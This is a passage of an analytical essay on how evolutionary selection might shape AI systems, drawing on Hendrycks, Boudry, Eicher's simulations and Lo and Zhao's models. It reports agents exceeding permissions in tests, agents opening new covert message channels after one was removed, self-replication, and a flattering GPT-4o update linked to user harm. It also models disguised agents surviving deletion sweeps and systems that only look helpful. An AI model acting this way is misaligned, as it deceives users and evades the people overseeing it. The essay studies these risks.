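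Suppose a million agents have escaped, and 1,000 of them disguise themselves as ordinary software. Investigators run repeated sweeps, each deleting 90 per cent of the undisguised agents but only half of the disguised ones, and the survivors double after each sweep. After five rounds of deletion and doubling, the population has fallen to about 1,300, but three quarters of the remaining agents are disguised. There are still 1,000 disguised agents, because doubling replaces the half that each sweep deletes. If disguised agents tripled after each sweep instead, their number would rise unless each sweep deleted at least two thirds of them. Sweeps that deleted more than two thirds would eventually eliminate them.

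The comparison with bacteria is limited because nobody ever controlled their reproduction. They were already dividing in enormous numbers, and antibiotics changed only which of them survived. The comparison is therefore a good guide to how hard it would be to remove AI systems that were already copying themselves in the wild, but a much weaker guide to whether a company's systems will start doing so.

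Boudry thinks that even feral AI would lead to a long arms race rather than catastrophe, as computer viruses have. He calls viruses the closest analogue to feral AI, and none has infected every computer in the decades that defenders have fought them. Yet *The Selfish Machine?* lists most computer viruses as a marginal case because they don't mutate. Some do alter their own code, but people write the new kinds. The stalemate is thus mostly between human attackers and human defenders, so it is limited evidence about programs that would adapt without a human author. His other precedents are that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey, but he notes that our ancestors drove several large animal species to extinction.

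### Copying, coordinating and evolving in late 2026

People still decide where nearly all AI systems run. If a model's weights are secret, its developer chooses which versions to train, how many machines to give each one and when to retire it, and customers influence those choices through what they pay for. Anyone with suitable hardware can decide to run a model whose weights are public. Agents have begun to do some of the copying themselves. When an agent uses its user's login to rent a server and copies itself there, the user still pays the bill and can stop paying.

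In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of replication tests. The tests divide replication into steps, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights out of a protected machine and keeping the new copy running. Models of that time could do many of the steps, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Evidence for the whole process has grown since. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Pan and colleagues as showing that AI systems can replicate themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint by Air and colleagues as showing that models can exploit weaknesses in other machines and copy themselves there. Although Müller and colleagues say that this ability is not yet a consequence of evolution, it removes one obstacle to autonomous selection.

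Agents can also cause trouble without copying themselves. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs. This shows that agents may go beyond their task, but the test did not involve evolutionary selection, because nothing an agent did in one run made similar agents more common in the next.

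AI agents can coordinate without evolving. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* reports that OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in an internal database during a security test, and found another channel after researchers removed the first. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to an investigation that the testing organisation METR published in August. A group this large can do things that a single agent can't, but however many messages its agents exchange, it evolves only if those with some inherited trait leave more descendants than the others.

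A search can even resemble evolution while the agents doing it stay the same. Lo and Zhao describe how roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for about 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. Their mathematical results varied and accumulated, but the agents themselves did not change. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do evolve, but they do not spread because they stay inside an experiment. A program that copied itself exactly onto a million computers would spread without evolving.

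Deployed commercial models show inheritance with unequal reproduction in a loose sense, since developers build new versions partly from old ones and extend some product lines while dropping others. This is directed selection because developers make the choices. Autonomous selection would require agents that copy themselves and meet Lewontin's conditions without anyone choosing among them. Müller and colleagues cite no such population, though they would have every reason to, and they suggest that evolvable AI may still be at its earliest stage.

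Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for five properties that together make a working evolutionary loop. Agents must be able to start new instances by themselves. Something, such as prompts, memories or code, must persist from one instance to the next, and some process must alter it. The agents must face selection pressure, which could come from a benchmark, a market or attempts to delete them. They also need access to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account. Agents like OpenClaw's can already have most of these properties, but there is not yet evidence that inherited differences among them affect how many descendants they leave.

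To settle the dispute, someone would need to follow such a population for several rounds of copying. The results would support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry if agents with habits their owners didn't want kept leaving more descendants, or if each attempt to remove agents left a larger share that were hard to remove. They would support Boudry if escaped agents died out once nobody paid for their servers, and if unwanted behaviour became rarer with each release, in both public and secret models. Boudry points to models' improving scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend. But tests can miss failures, so the rate of incidents in ordinary use would be better evidence.

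Tracking a population of agents also requires knowing which agent came from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover prompts, memories and merged models as well as weights. Without such records, an investigator who finds 10,000 agents with the same behavior can't tell whether that behavior helped them spread or one customer copied the same agent 10,000 times.

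## What spreads when people choose which systems to keep

When people choose which AI systems to copy, a system's fitness depends on what they notice about it. A customer keeps paying for an assistant that seems useful, and a developer releases the version with the best test scores. Being useful helps a system in both cases, but so does anything else that makes it look good to the person choosing.

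The Price equation shows how much selection changes the average of each trait. Suppose users rate a company's assistants, each rating is the sum of an assistant's helpfulness and flattery, and the company copies assistants in proportion to their ratings. If helpfulness and flattery vary independently, the covariance of each with fitness is proportional to its own variance. When the variances are equal, average helpfulness and average flattery rise by the same amount per round. When the standard deviation of flattery is twice that of helpfulness, average flattery rises four times as fast. Discarding every assistant with poor skills narrows the spread in helpfulness, so differences in ratings then depend more on flattery.

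### A signal the test can see and a value it can't

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this problem with simulated populations of abstract models, not real language models. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its behaviour. A belief has an alignment signal, which is how good it looks on a test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in use. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative, even if there is no intention to deceive.

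Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score depends on their signals. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Eicher used this method throughout but varied the selection pressure. At the weakest setting in one comparison, a model that scores 0.1 more than another is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen, and at the strongest about 4.5 times. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal, written ρ. If beliefs come from a normal distribution, the deceptive share at the start is

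$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25 per cent when signal and value are unrelated, about 10 per cent at a correlation of 0.8, and zero when they match perfectly.

With exact copying and no correlation, the share of deceptive beliefs rose to an average of 35 per cent over 50 runs. The test removed beliefs that looked bad, whether or not they did harm, and harmful beliefs that looked good partly replaced them. Deceptive beliefs could still become fixed at a correlation of 0.8, though the outcome varied between runs. Stronger selection pressure made populations settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled.

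The final test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, but average true value ranged from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. A developer who looked only at the scores could not have told these populations apart.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. The benign and deceptive clusters had the same average signal, so the test couldn't separate them. Deceptive beliefs ended at 32 per cent when the deceptive cluster supplied 10 per cent of the starting beliefs, and at 55 per cent when it supplied half. These figures overstate the growth, because the final count includes every harmful belief with a positive signal, including any from the neutral cluster.

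Mutation replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, which gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest pressure, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But with mutation, true value fell from −0.058 under the weakest pressure to −0.083 under the strongest, so populations became much better at the test and slightly more harmful.

Eicher also compared an unchanged baseline with several changes to testing. Making the evaluator gradually better at telling value from signal cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not clearly change scores and lowered true value by 0.06. Combining both changes with mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.12.

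Eicher concludes that only combining the changes improved all three measures, including test scores, but the paper's results show no detectable difference in scores between the combination and the baseline. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so the new questions, which did harm on their own, may have contributed nothing to the combination. The safest lesson from the results seems to be to use a better evaluator. The lower scores that came with it matter to a developer who uses scores to sell its systems, but users lose nothing if the systems do less harm.

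### The flattering version of GPT-4o

For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model released in ChatGPT in May 2024, OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, the company then tried these on some of its users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner, as users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

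OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what pleases them. Engineers had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

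OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

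In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying users protested, and the company brought it back within days. The restored model had a reputation for flattery, as did the separate update that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that some users had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that nobody had ever supported them before.

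OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after a six-month reprieve. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them tried to build their own versions through the API, the service that lets outside software use OpenAI's models. The campaign was still going in October, when one supporter asked OpenAI to publish the weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位). The model is due to leave the API too on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

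The April episode resembles selection because rival versions existed, users' reactions helped decide which one OpenAI copied to everyone, and the copies were exact. But there was no inheritance over further rounds, because OpenAI went back to an earlier version and HH did not become the parent of the next candidates. The flattery itself came largely from training on users' ratings, not from selection.

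In August, users' attachment extended one model's life, which counts towards fitness if the model can leave successors in the extra time. OpenAI also says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But engineers can add warmth to a new model without building it from the old one, and that warmth would count as transmission change in the Price equation. Showing that selection favoured warmth would require a record of many versions in which the warmer ones repeatedly became parents.

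### Buyers who reject what harms them

OpenAI's retreat in April supports a more hopeful view, which the economist Tyler Cowen put to Hendrycks in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen argues that, at least early on, people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthless employees or research assistants, so he sees no reason to assume they will choose ruthless AI. He faults Hendrycks for leaving these choices out and asks for a formal model that includes them.

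Cowen also suggests that people could use the contracts economists have devised for paying someone whose work they can't fully observe. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that don't mind risk. Risk-averse systems would work less than they should, and people would stop investing in any that did no work at all.

Eicher's simulations leave out the correction Cowen relies on, since a belief's harm never reduces the number of copies. Eicher lists a penalty for very harmful beliefs as future work. But Cowen's claim that AI will evolve to please people also has a weakness, because HH pleased people. A contract that pays for results has the same weakness if the buyer misjudges the results. Cowen's argument works best for faults that buyers discover and dislike.

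Buyers must also discover those faults quickly enough. Suppose a flattering assistant leaves 2.0 copies per round and an honest one leaves 1.8, like types B and A in the data centre. The flattering type's share falls only if buyers reject more than 10 per cent of its copies in every round. If they reject 5 per cent, its share still grows, but more slowly. OpenAI could withdraw every copy of HH within days because it controlled them all. A developer can't do this once it has published a model's weights.

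A harmful system is corrected more slowly when the people it harms like it. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates some early signs of trouble to March 2025, before the HH update, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Such users have little reason to press thumbs-down. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the reporters' finding that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't all be blamed on one update, and the count doesn't establish what caused each crisis. But they came to public attention far more slowly than the flattery that OpenAI corrected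 over a weekend.

### When people restore the systems that helped them

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) contains a formal model of the kind Cowen wanted. Each running AI instance takes either an aligned action, which serves people but uses a fraction $c$ of the resources available for replication, or a self-directed action, which devotes all of those resources to replication. Instances inherit a probability of taking the aligned action.

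In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a failure, such as a fault in shared weights or hardware, hits a whole lineage at once with probability $p$. People then restore aligned instances with probability $s$ and self-directed ones with probability $1-s$. The lineage may also be able to restore itself to some degree.

Helping people therefore works like insurance, since it slows a lineage's growth in normal times but helps it survive a failure. If people restore only aligned instances and the lineage can't restore itself, a wholly self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure, but one that mixes self-directed action with helping people keeps some of its instances. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so avoiding a near-total loss can be worth growing slightly less in every normal generation.

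When people offer restoration but no everyday rewards, and restore aligned instances more often than others, the share of aligned actions that gives the fastest long-run growth is

$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

where $h_A/h_H$ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself relative to people's capacity to restore it. Results below zero count as zero, and results above one count as one. The $p/c$ term is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts for restoration that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the last for restoration that the lineage provides itself. For a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these shares:

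| People's accuracy ($s$) | Lineage can't restore itself | Lineage has a fifth of people's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |

Dependence on people is not enough to produce helpful behaviour. If people restore all AI instances equally, selection removes the aligned ones, because they use resources to help people and the others don't. Their help may also make people richer and better able to support AI, but this gives aligned instances no relative advantage because every lineage benefits, as with Yudkowsky's Frodo gene.

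Everyday rewards change the result, which supports Cowen. Selection favours consistently aligned action if the extra reward for it makes up for the lost output. If buyers recognise aligned action with 90 per cent accuracy and it reduces an instance's output by 10 per cent, the reward has to be worth at least 12.5 per cent of normal output. Buyers who pay more for real help could therefore make it spread even without any failures, provided they can usually recognise it.

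The insurance argument is less secure for copies of one model that behave alike. Lo and Zhao's main model assumes that instances act independently, so a lineage can always have some of each kind, but they also work out the case in which all instances act together. In the example above with 90 per cent accuracy, independent instances stop helping once the lineage's own capacity reaches about 32 per cent of people's. If all instances act together, always helping stops being the best policy at about 2.5 per cent.

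Selection may favour some helpful behaviour, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from wide ranges, without everyday rewards or self-restoration. The aligned share exceeded the level the human population needed in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding an everyday reward of 20 per cent raised that to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao warn that these are not probabilities of real outcomes, since nobody has measured the parameters. The paper is a draft, and AI systems supplied several of the derivations, which the researchers reviewed. It also defines alignment by behaviour, so its results can't show which goals produce the helpful behaviour.

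GPT-4o's return in August 2025 was roughly this kind of restoration, since users who felt it had helped them demanded it back. It is harder to tell whether they were right. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some isolated users could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that others might grieve for it as they would for a lost friend.

### Penalties and what happens after they end

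People can also punish bad behaviour by restricting the systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a penalty. One stays self-directed, one really helps, one only looks helpful, and one replicates where people can't restrict it. In their example, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, looking helpful by 15 per cent, and escaping restriction by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten.

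The helpful type grows fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an instance's offspring. With a weaker penalty, self-directed instances still grow faster than helpful ones. A stronger penalty removes too many offspring of helpful instances that evaluators misjudge, while the type that only looks helpful is never penalised. With a 90 per cent penalty, the helpful type grows at 0.819 times the unpenalised rate and the type that looks helpful at 0.85 times. Halving the evaluators' error rate removes the upper limit in this example. But if looking helpful takes less effort than helping, as flattery often does compared with good advice, no penalty makes the helpful type grow fastest. Harris reaches a similar conclusion about deception in his model of self-designing AI.

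Helpful behaviour lasts only while people keep rewarding it. Judging AI systems takes effort, and people who don't judge them may still benefit when others do. In Lo and Zhao's model, if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who judge carefully leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. That would take many human generations, but a company can stop paying for careful evaluation within a year if its competitors evaluate the systems.

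If restrictions end and people restore all systems equally, helpful lineages shrink relative to self-directed ones, and they shrink faster the more helping reduces their reproduction. With 50 AI generations per human generation, a 5 per cent reduction in each AI generation shrinks a fully aligned lineage by about 92 per cent relative to a self-directed one within one human generation.

The decline can be much slower if people keep favouring helpful systems, but too weakly to prevent it. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, starting from populations that penalties and rewards had made mostly aligned. Averaged over the first human generation after the penalties and rewards ended, at least 87 per cent of actions were still aligned, although the aligned share was falling towards between 20 and 48 per cent. It took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People could watch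 such systems behave well for decades and see little sign of how far alignment would eventually fall.

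## What spreads when AI systems compete for resources on their own

If people stopped choosing which AI systems to copy, a system's fitness would depend on how much computing power it could obtain, how many copies it made with that power and how long those copies kept running. Hendrycks gives the best-known account of what would then spread, and argues that competition is pushing AI in that direction. His argument has five premises:

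1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ in their goals and abilities.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of system will spread further than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will leave people with less and less real choice over which kinds spread.
5. Natural selection favours selfish systems over altruistic ones.

He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He also expects a feedback loop in which selfish systems take control from people, which gives selection even more influence.

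Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean only that a system's behaviour helps its own information to spread. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish because he gets to father more of his own. An AI that automates a job and puts someone out of work can be selfish in this sense without knowing what a person is. An AI that sacrifices itself for its copies can also be selfish, like a worker bee that dies defending relatives. For simplicity, Hendrycks also often calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards people.

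This definition ignores motives, which limits what the conclusion can show. EJT, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point in reply to *AI and Evolution* (2023), a post summarising Hendrycks's paper. A parent who loves a child has an unselfish motive, but the care is selfish in the evolutionary sense because it spreads the parent's genes. A babysitter who only wants the money has a selfish motive, but her care is unselfish in the evolutionary sense if it helps a stranger's child grow up and leaves her with fewer children of her own. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would count as selfish if caring led to more copies of it. To reach a worrying conclusion, Hendrycks also has to show that caring about people reduces the number of copies an AI leaves.

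### How far the premises hold

Hendrycks expects many different AI systems because users want different things and because varied groups are more robust and make better decisions. By Condorcet's jury theorem, which he cites, a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter if each voter is right more often than not and they err independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the theorem is a reason to use several models. But one type could still displace the rest, and the theorem concerns skills more than goals. The better reason to expect goals to differ is that developers, users and agents keep changing the files.

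Hendrycks says that any similarity between one generation and the next is enough for inheritance, but weak inheritance can cancel an advantage, as it did for type B when a tenth of its offspring reverted. Nobody doubts that some kinds of AI will spread further than others. Together with the premises about variation and inheritance, this shows only that a population can change, not in which direction.

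The claim that competition will weaken human choice is less certain. Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has written advertisements for a year without needing correction. The company stops checking its work, gives it vaguer instructions, and eventually lets it use bank accounts and hire and fire people. Rivals that keep people in charge fall behind. Leaders at war might accept what they believe is a 10 per cent risk of losing control of autonomous weapons if they are certain they would lose the war without them. Hendrycks doesn't think it helps to call such choices artificial selection, because competition forces people to pick the most competitive system.

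Boudry and Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market has to favour selfish AI systems. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing and competing without human supervision could pose a grave danger, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats this point.

Hendrycks's story about the company also conflates delegating work to an AI with delegating the choice of which AI to use. A company can let an AI do all its advertising and still decide each year which AI to renew. It loses that decision only if the system gets hardware the company can't reclaim, or if replacing the system becomes too expensive. Hendrycks expects replacement to become too expensive, since systems may become so entangled with daily operations that nobody dares to remove them. This has happened with old banking software, although banks do eventually replace it.

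### Traits that help almost everywhere, and traits that depend on the neighbours

A lineage's size next month is its size now, plus the copies it makes, minus the copies it loses. Copying takes computing power, so in almost any environment selection favours systems that obtain it, or the money and passwords that give access to it. Selection also favours systems that run reliably and avoid removal, because each copy lost offsets a copy made.

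These tendencies describe lineages, and not every system in a lineage needs to show them. As Hendrycks notes, selfishness doesn't always involve self-preservation or hoarding power. An agent that gives half its computing power to its offspring has less power but may have more descendants. An old agent may leave more descendants by deleting itself if that frees enough memory for two newer copies. A single shared weakness can wipe out a lineage of perfect clones, so some variety among offspring may help a lineage survive.

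Resources that aren't used for copying don't help a lineage either. Hendrycks points out that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example of a harmless goal taken to disastrous lengths, would do badly against AIs without such an obsession. The map-cataloguing agents in the data centre lost ground for the same reason. Cruelty can be as wasteful as kindness, since an agent that goes out of its way to hurt people uses resources that its rivals put into copying. Competition therefore favours indifference to anything that doesn't affect copying, which is dangerous even without cruelty if people need the same land and electricity.

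Other traits can either increase or reduce the number of copies, depending on whom a system deals with.

| Trait | Tends to increase copies when | Tends to reduce copies when |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Victims can't fight back, or the prize is worth more than a lost fight costs | Opponents can do serious damage |
| Deception | The parties won't meet again and checking is expensive | Victims find out, stop dealing with the system and warn others |
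| Honesty | Partners can check claims and come back for more | Nobody can tell honest systems from liars |
| Trade | Others own things that are cheaper to buy than to make or steal | The system can make or take everything it needs |

The biologist John Maynard Smith's hawk–dove game shows how aggression can limit itself. Suppose two agents meet over idle servers that can run four extra copies of an agent. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the winner gains four copies while the loser loses ten, an average loss of three each. If only one is aggressive, the other backs off and gains nothing, while the aggressive agent gains all four. Two yielding agents share the servers and gain two copies each. Aggression spreads while it is rare, but stops at 40 per cent of the population, where both types do equally well. If the loser of a fight lost only three copies, aggression would spread to the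 whole population.

Hendrycks also argues more generally that competition selects against scruples. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent with the rule "never break the law" can do, and more, so it should usually do better. EJT replies that an altruistic AI doesn't have to follow strict rules and could also lie when lying would help people. But extra options can deter partners. If customers can inspect both agents, they will give access to their bank accounts to the one that can't steal. Scruples may therefore help an agent compete when others can verify them, and otherwise only hold it back.

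### Why exact copies help one another

The biologist William Hamilton found in 1964 when selection favours helping another individual at a cost to oneself:

$$rb>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper's fitness, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient's fitness, and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness between exact copies is one, if other types are also present in the population. *The Meaning of Death* applies this to infections in which all the parasites are clones. In this case, selection favours altruism whenever the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the altruist. Towards people, an AI system's relatedness is zero, because people carry nothing that the system passes on.

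Suppose the agents in a data centre multiply 1.8-fold per generation. Initially, a tenth of them are helpers, and each helper gives up enough resources to make 0.1 copies so that another agent gains enough to make 0.3.

| Who receives the help | Growth of helpers | Growth of non-helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the helper | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Agents picked at random | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| People, who give nothing back | 1.7 | 1.8 |

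If helpers help only their own copies, they grow as fast as type B did and would make up half the population after about 21 generations. If help goes to agents at random, helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount, but only helpers give anything up. If it goes to people, no agent gains anything, so making the help a hundred times more valuable to people wouldn't change the bottom row.

Harm to people doesn't change the result either, unless it provokes a reaction that leaves the lineage with fewer copies. If an agent can give up 0.1 to give a copy 0.3 by taking electricity from a hospital, its lineage grows just as fast as if the electricity had been spare. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AI systems nepotistic. He compares how they would likely treat people to how we treat cows, which are more closely related to us than any AI is. His paper reverses Hamilton's inequality,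 but his conclusion follows from the correct version.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested Hamilton's rule on simulated robots in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot's neural network had 33 connection weights, which evolved over 500 generations. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or shared it among the other seven. Waibel and colleagues varied the mix of clones and unrelated robots, as well as the ratio of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

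Sharing became common among the robots whenever their relatedness was greater than the sharer's loss divided by the recipients' gain, and stayed rare when it was lower. When the two were equal, chance determined how much the robots shared. Among unrelated robots, hardly any sharing evolved even when the sharer lost only a hundredth of what the recipients gained. The robots couldn't recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so helping copies can evolve without any understanding of kinship, as long as the help usually reaches copies.

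### Relatedness is not shared code

It would be easy to think that agents with nearly identical files must have a relatedness near one. But relatedness measures similarity compared with the rest of the population. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula

$$r=\frac{Q-\bar Q}{1-\bar Q},$$

where $Q$ is the chance that helper and recipient share the inherited trait, and $\bar Q$ is the chance that two random members of the population do. If 90 per cent of agents run one model and the rest run another, two random agents match 82 per cent of the time. Agents that meet at random therefore have a relatedness of zero, although they usually run the same model. If something raised the match rate between helpers and recipients to 91 per cent, relatedness would be 0.5. If every agent in the population is the same, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and selection has nothing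 to act on.

The agents have to match in their tendency to help. Agents with identical weights can have different notes, and one agent's notes may include an instruction to accept help and never return it. If copies of the model help any agent with the same weights, that instruction will spread among them. Comparing hashes of the weights would not reveal which agents cheat, so the agents would also have to check one another's notes.

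It can also be useless for an agent to help its copies if those copies compete with each other for space. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* subtracts a separate term for this competition in its version of Hamilton's rule. Suppose a server has room for ten agents, all of them helpers, and new copies can't leave it. By helping each other, they make 20 copies per round instead of 18, but the server still has room for only ten agents. The helpers gain only if their extra copies can move to servers where other types are running.

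### The gene that saves its species

A behavior can help every agent in a population, including the one that performs it, and still not spread. The Frodo gene in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* saves its whole species, but its share of the gene pool stays the same because those without the gene benefit just as much.

A trait that protects all agents equally becomes rarer if it slows the growth of the agents that have it. Suppose the owner of a data centre will permanently cut the power if the agents use too much electricity, and that they stay below the limit as long as at least a fifth of them restrain their use. Restraint reduces an agent's growth by 5 per cent. If half the agents are restrained at the start, the power stays on for everyone, but the restrained share falls to 48.7 per cent after one generation. After 28 generations it drops below a fifth, and the owner cuts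 the power to all of them. Selection can't prevent this, because the unrestrained agents benefit just as much from the others' restraint until the power is cut.

The same problem could arise among AI systems that had escaped human control. If one lineage's attacks might provoke people into shutting down computer networks everywhere, peaceful behaviour would protect every lineage, including the attackers. Because the attackers would share this protection, it would not cause selection to favour peaceful lineages.

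Restraint could spread if the danger were local. Suppose there are 100 data centres, each with its own power switch, and agents from the surviving centres refill any that are switched off. An agent's restraint then mainly protects the agents in its own centre, some of which are also restrained. The benefit no longer reaches everyone equally, so restraint can spread if centres are switched off often enough for the benefit to outweigh the disadvantage of being restrained.

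### Reciprocity

Agents that share no inherited traits can also help each other if the help comes back. *Evolution of Cooperation* credits this idea to Robert Trivers, who used it to explain cooperation among non-relatives. Suppose two agents can exchange favours that cost the giver $c$ and bring the receiver $b$, and that after each exchange they meet again with probability $w$. A pair that keeps cooperating gains $b-c$ each time, over an average of $1/(1-w)$ meetings. An agent that takes a favour without returning it gains $b$ once, if its partner then stops helping. Cooperation pays better when

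$$\frac{b-c}{1-w}>b,\quad\text{or}\quad w>\frac{c}{b}.$$

With a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 0.3, the agents need more than a one in three chance of meeting again.

Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings. *Dynamic utility* gives a version in which agents know one another's record with probability $q$. Among agents that help everyone except known cheats, a cheat receives help only when its partner doesn't know its record, so it gains $(1-q)b$ on average. A cooperator gains $b-c$. Cooperation therefore survives if $q$ is greater than $c/b$, which is again one third in the example.

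For software, both conditions depend on how hard it is to change identity. A program that cheats its partners can restart on another server under a new name, which lowers $q$. If partners can trace an agent's lineage, however, one copy's cheating may drive customers away from a million others. Traceable lineages would then have more reason to be honest than individual people do, because an agent's copies will meet its partners again even if the agent itself is about to shut down.

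Selection favours helping partners who can return favours or damage an agent's reputation, and only for as long as they can. Agents can therefore cooperate without being kind. They might trade honestly with each other for years and still ignore everyone who has nothing to offer.

### Groups of altruists

Helpers can grow more slowly than non-helpers in every group and still become more common overall. Suppose one data centre has 80 helpers and 20 non-helpers, and another has 20 helpers and 80 non-helpers. Helpers again lower their own growth factor by 0.1 to raise that of a random agent in their own centre by 0.3. In the first centre, helpers grow 1.94-fold and non-helpers 2.04-fold. In the second, the figures are 1.76 and 1.86. The helpers' overall share rises from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent because most of them are in the centre where both types grow faster.

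Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines relatedness as the chance that a helper's partner helps minus the chance that a non-helper's partner does. Here relatedness is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, just above the third required for helping to spread. The gain lasts only if new groups keep forming in which helpers are mostly with other helpers. If the two centres stay closed, non-helpers go on displacing helpers inside each.

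Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, modelled groups that split when they grow too large. Groups of cooperators grow and split faster, and each split pushes out another group. When selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation has the advantage if

$$\frac{b}{c}>1+\frac{n}{m},$$

where $n$ is the maximum group size and $m$ is the number of groups. If helping brings three times what it costs, ten groups of up to ten agents would favour it, but ten groups of up to fifty would not.

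EJT thinks group selection could be stronger among AI systems than among animals. Among animals, an egoist can enter a group of altruists by pretending to be altruistic, or be born into the group through a mutation. But AI systems might read one another's code, so pretending would be difficult. An altruistic AI would also want any system it created to share its goals, which would make egoistic offspring less likely. Groups of altruists could then keep egoists out and outgrow groups of egoists.

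This reply works only if agents recognise each other fairly accurately. Suppose agents meet at random, helpers help only those they judge to be helpers, and each act of help takes 0.1 from the helper and gives 0.3 to the recipient. If their judgements are 90 per cent accurate, helpers increase their share of the population once they make up more than about 6 per cent of it. At 80 per cent accuracy, they need about 17 per cent. Below these thresholds, their share shrinks because they give too much help to egoists they have misjudged. To spread in a large population, a few altruists would have to start in groups of their own or recognise each other almost perfectly.

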